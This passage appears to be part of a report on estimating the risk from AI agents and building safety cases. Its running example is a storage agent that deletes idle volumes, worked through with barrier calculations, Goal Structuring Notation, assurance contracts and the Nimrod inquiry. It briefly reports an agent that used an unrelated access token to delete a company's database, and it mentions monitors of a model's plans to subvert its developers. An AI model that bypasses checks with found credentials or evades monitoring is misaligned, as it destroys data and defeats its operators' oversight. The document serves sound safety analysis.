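These reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many actions agents took or how many failures went unreported. Kumar and colleagues add that companies seldom report the controls that worked. NASA likewise warns that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects cannot show the total frequency of a problem or a stable trend.

Suppose an analyst finds four public reports of permanent data loss caused by storage agents in one year. The estimated rate of such losses depends almost entirely on two numbers the analyst has to guess.

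| Proposals by such agents that year | Share of losses reported | Losses per million proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | 4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 | 80 |
| 100 million | All | 0.04 |
| 100 million | 1 in 20 | 0.8 |

The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest. The storage example's figure of about 50 losses per million proposals falls within this range, so the four reports are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

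Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much agents were used. The replay project's catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. If the use of agents doubled, incidents per action rose about 3.5 times, but if it grew twentyfold, they fell by almost two-thirds. Greater press interest could also account for part of the increase.

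The storage company can avoid this problem by recording every proposal and every wrong deletion, including those it reverses. At the error rates used to estimate 0.52 losses, it will wrongly delete about 36 volumes a year, enough to estimate the rate of wrong deletions to within about a third. Each quarter's count will be incomplete until the quarterly jobs have run.

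## Building a safety case from the evidence

A company needs more than failure rates to decide whether to let its agent delete volumes. In a safety case, the company makes a claim about the system, explains why the claim should hold and cites the evidence.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore energy, carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its system meets it.

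Evidence needs an argument to connect it to a claim. Fifty-nine successful test restores support a 5% limit on the backup's failure rate only if the tested volumes resemble the ones the agent would wrongly delete. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the two.

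The case must also state its context. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two parts of a context, a boundary around the system and the conditions in which the claim holds. If the storage company draws the boundary around only the agent and the policy check, nobody has to consider an access token left in an unrelated file, like the one an agent used to delete PocketOS's database. The company could extend the boundary to include the cloud provider's data centres, but it would then have to argue about equipment it does not control.

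### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). According to Feakins and colleagues, evidence from 2014 indicated that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the main symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones. A circle holds a solution, which is GSN's term for a reference to evidence. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks an unfinished branch.

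An extension of GSN records doubts. A *rebuttal* is a supported counter-argument, while an *undercutting defeater* is a fact that weakens an argument without showing its conclusion is false. Suppose the company claims that its policy check misses at most 11% of unsafe proposals and cites Anthropic's test of its classifier. The independent test in which the same product missed 81% of dangerous actions is a rebuttal. Anthropic's test used clearly dangerous coding commands, which is an undercutting defeater because the result may not carry over to idle volumes. The company then has to find better evidence, weaken the claim or mark it as defeated.

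### A case for the storage agent

The top claim needs a number, a setting and a time limit. For the storage agent it could read:

*From 1 January to 30 June, when the agent proposes deleting idle volumes in the company's European accounts, the probability of permanently losing live data is at most 0.000001 per proposal, for up to 5,000 proposals.*

A rate of one loss per million proposals matches the company's target of one loss in 100 years, assuming 10,000 proposals a year. The context would also include the model version, the agent's permissions and the backup locations. Seven sub-claims support the top claim.

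| Sub-claim | Evidence the company could offer | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of proposals are unsafe | The agent's choices on last year's volume lists, compared with later use | The company has added seasonal jobs since |
| The policy check misses few unsafe proposals | Test proposals built from volumes that came back into use | The check and the agent read the same labels |
| The approver rejects some of those it misses | Test proposals mixed into the normal list | Approvers may tire on long lists |
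| The deletion window fails for at most 10% of wrong deletions | Records of when owners reported missing volumes | Owners of quarterly volumes notice late |
| The backup fails for at most 14.5% of the rest | Restores of volumes after a real deletion | Some backups may be on the deleted volume |
| Each rate holds for proposals that got past the earlier barriers | Tests of the barriers in sequence | A cause nobody tested may defeat several at once |
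| The list of hazards leaves out no significant path | A systematic analysis, plus past incidents | An agent may find credentials that let it skip every check |

The sixth row is the independence claim, worded so that it can be true even of barriers that read the same labels.

Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that, without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that a hazard list includes every significant risk. Mylius applied STPA, the control-based method, to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI research agent and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss.

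Listing every path to a loss matters more as the loss rate in the top claim gets smaller. If an unlisted path causes one loss every 50 years, the company will miss its target of one every 100 years, however good its barriers are.

### The estimate with measured miss rates

The company does not yet have its own miss rates, so it can start with published ones. Automated checks missed 11% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's comparison and 81% in the independent test on ambiguous operations tasks. Human testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The other inputs stay at 2% for unsafe proposals, 10% for the deletion window and 14.5% for the backup.

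0.02 × 0.11 × 0.86 × 0.1 × 0.145 ≈ 0.00003

0.02 × 0.81 × 0.86 × 0.1 × 0.145 ≈ 0.0002

At 10,000 proposals a year, the company should expect between 0.3 and 2 permanent losses a year. These estimates are 27 times and about 200 times the limit in the top claim, so the company cannot make this claim for its present system.

The range shows the effect of one uncertain input and is not a confidence interval. The 2%, the 10% and the 14.5% are still invented. Both miss rates and the approval rate come from coding agents, whose users review many small commands rather than lists of volumes.

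Dependence between the barriers could raise the estimate. Using the 95% approval rate for commands that the classifier had missed raises the range only slightly, to between 0.3 and 2.2 losses a year. The deletion window could matter much more. If it fails for half of the volumes that get past both checks, the range at the 86% approval rate is between 1.4 and 10 losses a year.

### What each barrier is worth

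The analyst can measure how much protection a barrier gives by removing it from the calculation and dividing the resulting risk by the original risk. Reliability engineers call this ratio the *risk achievement worth*.

| Barrier removed | Expected losses a year | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 to 2.0 | |
| Deletion window | 2.7 to 20 | Tenfold |
| Backup | 1.9 to 14 | Sevenfold |
| Policy check | 2.5 | Ninefold if it misses 11%, a quarter if it misses 81% |
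| Human approver | 0.32 to 2.3 | A sixth |

Most of the protection comes from the recovery layers rather than the approver. With the 95% approval rate, removing the approver would raise the risk by only about 5%. This should worry a company that treats human approval as its main safeguard, although these figures come from testers with nothing at stake.

The table shows which barriers' removal would raise the risk most, but not which barrier to improve first. Because the barriers' failure rates are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total risk, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. The approver may be a good candidate, since a more informative display cut approvals of unsafe proposals from 55% to 24% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

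To meet the top claim, the company could first move every backup to separate storage, which lowers the backup's failure rate to 5% and the estimate to between 0.09 and 0.7 losses a year. It could then keep a snapshot of each deleted volume for a year in an account the agent cannot reach. If the snapshot fails no more than 1% of the time, even when the other barriers have failed, the estimate falls to between 0.001 and 0.007 losses a year, which is within the target. About 300 test restores without a failure would support the 1% figure.

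This margin disappears if the window fails for half of the wrongly deleted volumes, because the higher estimate then becomes 0.035. The company could restore the margin by blocking access to volumes for a full quarter before deleting them.

### How much risk to accept

The company chose the target of one loss in 100 years, and the safety case should explain why. Site reliability engineers often set such limits with an *error budget*. If a service is meant to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers can release risky changes until they have used up that budget, and then they stop and work on reliability.

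An error budget suits frequent harm that people can repair. With permanent losses, the first one uses up the entire budget without warning, so the company should instead set a budget for an earlier event, such as a wrong deletion that outlasts the recovery window, so that the data must be restored from backup.

Suppose the company's limit is four such events a year. If the policy check misses 11% of unsafe proposals, the company should expect 1.9 events a year and would exceed the limit in about 4% of years. If the check misses 81%, the company should expect 14 events a year and would exceed the limit after about four months on average. Tracking events against the limit would therefore show the company fairly quickly which miss rate is closer to the truth.

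The agent can also be judged against the record of human operators. Suppose the company's engineers used to delete 2,000 idle volumes a year and got 0.5% of them wrong. With the original window and backup, their ten wrong deletions would cause 0.145 permanent losses a year. On the optimistic estimate, the agent wrongly deletes 19 of about 9,800 volumes a year, or 0.2%, which causes 0.27 permanent losses. The agent is more accurate per deletion, but the company loses data almost twice as often. Comparing error rates per deletion is fair if engineers would otherwise have had to delete the same volumes, but annual losses are the right comparison if they would have left most of those volumes alone.

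Extra protection also takes time. British safety regulation uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a *risk owner*, the person responsible for accepting a risk, can stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose an idle volume costs €20 a month, so blocking access for three months before deletion costs €60. If a permanent loss costs €2 million, the recalculated risk equals an expected loss of €55 to €400 per proposal. Blocking access could remove much of that risk. Even on the optimistic estimate, €60 is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so the company should block access before deleting the volume.

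The same test can justify skipping approval during an outage. Suppose each minute of an outage costs €1,000 and waking an engineer to approve a restart takes 15 minutes, so the wait costs €15,000. If 2% of proposed restarts are wrong, each wrong restart costs €50,000 and the engineer refuses 14% of the wrong ones, approval saves an average of €140 per proposed restart. The company would do better to let the agent restart programs within narrow limits and spend the engineer's time elsewhere.

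### From the case to the agent's permissions

A safety case has no effect on an agent that can ignore its conditions. The assurance contract that Bilal and colleagues propose is one way to turn those conditions into limits on the agent. A contract for a storage agent at L2, where a person approves each change, might contain these terms.

| Term | Storage agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read volume lists, labels and usage; propose deletions; delete only through the gateway that enforces the gates |
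| Required evidence | A year of usage records, the owner's name and the location of every copy |
| Gates | Policy check, human approval and a verified copy in separate storage |
| Execution budget | At most ten deletions per run and 40 per day |
| Rollout | Block access for a quarter, then delete |
| Rollback | Restore access within minutes; keep a snapshot for a year |
| Audit | Record every proposal, decision and restore |

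The limit of ten deletions per run reduces the damage when one early mistake leads to many bad proposals. A company that wants to move the agent to L3 would have to say which stronger gates will replace the approver.

Bilal and colleagues also suggest a simple score for deciding when a change may run:

risk score = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Novelty measures how far a change departs from patterns known to be safe, and coverage measures how well the checks exercise what the change affects. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. The change runs only if it passes the policy check and other required checks and its score is below the limit for that autonomy level.

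For storage, the company could define coverage as the share of the past year for which it has usage data. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a deletion scores 0.1 for both blast radius and novelty. With a full year of data, its risk score is 0.07. With only 32 days of data, the score is 0.34, so a limit of 0.2 would stop the deletion of a volume whose quarterly use does not appear in those 32 days. The analyst should not put this score in the event tree, because it is not a probability.

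Bilal and colleagues would also require the agent to ask the operator which change they want when a vague instruction allows two that pass every check but would have different effects. For example, an agent told to "remove old test volumes" might find two lists of volumes that fit, and should not choose between them. The contract is their own synthesis, and they do not present it as a control tested in a live system.

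### When to reopen the case

Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should stay in use from the start of development until the system's retirement. The storage company should reopen its case when:

- it changes the model, its instructions or its permissions
- it acquires a new kind of workload, such as seasonal jobs
- it changes a check, a retention rule or the location of backups
- a barrier's measured failure rate exceeds its stated limit, or the error budget runs out
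- an incident anywhere reveals a path that the hazard list lacks
- the time limit in the top claim expires

A year without losses is not enough reason for the company to skip a review. At the expected rate of 0.27 losses a year, the chance of such a year is 76%, and it would still be 13% if the expected rate were two.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

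Software can enforce the time limit. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every OpenAI research job involving agentic inference must link to an approved safety case. If the central control service becomes unavailable, all requests for model output fail. The storage company's software could similarly refuse any deletion whose safety case has expired.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. Nimrod XV230 caught fire after air-to-air refuelling over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in the 2009 Nimrod Review that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

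The Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* adds that earlier incidents should have served as warnings. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultancy fees for the second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million and argues that the case diverted resources from managing safety.

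A storage company could easily repeat this mistake. The team that wants a lower storage bill also has the best access to the evidence, and collecting clean restores is easier than looking for quarterly jobs. A long safety case makes the problem worse. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents, and note that reviewers of such cases may focus on presentation instead of the argument.

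Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team misused the method. Human Factors 101 quotes the judge Lord Cullen, who wrote after a rail disaster that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

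Good intentions do little to stop a team from reaching the answer it wants, so companies need procedures that bring out disagreement, such as recording doubts in the safety case and giving the case to people who gain nothing from its approval. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will check claims about, for example, whether monitors could detect a model's plans to subvert its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. The post criticises the arrangement for giving assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

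Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers of safety cases and related documents. The models found some real faults, but they also invented problems or gave advice too general to use, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The storage company could test a human or model reviewer by putting a few false numbers in the case and counting how many the reviewer finds, as Murray and colleagues did with their cybersecurity expert.

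### Safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI models grew after *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and similar proposals. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that this work used the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Researchers mostly judge whether a finished model is safe to release by citing tests in which it showed no dangerous ability or behaviour. Aircraft engineers support a claim of safety with the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, as well as with tests in which the aircraft did not crash.

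For the storage agent, a safety case based only on tests before release would cite the agent's low rate of unsafe proposals. A case covering the whole life of the system would also cite that the company had moved backups off the volumes, kept a copy outside the agent's reach and changed both arrangements when its workload changed. Those design decisions reduce the estimated risk far more than any plausible improvement in the approver would.

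Feakins and colleagues also discuss the objection that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should just collect evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their example, on deceptive models and dangerous weapons knowledge, shows how to organise the argument but gives no probability of harm. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on such complex systems. This is less of a problem for the storage agent, whose barriers are mostly conventional software.

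OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its own process. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among OpenAI's new processes. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and several layers of protection reduce dependence on any one of them. OpenAI's adoption of safety cases shows that a leading developer finds the method useful, but it does not show that the developer's cases are correct.

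Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, and that auditors under commercial pressure would therefore approve dangerous models on the basis of unprincipled judgements. Westover is criticising the use of safety cases to control the pace of AI development, where the possible harm is far larger than a lost storage volume and much harder to test for.

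The point about pressure also applies to the storage company, so its risk owner should be someone who is accountable for lost data, not the manager whose budget benefits from each deletion.
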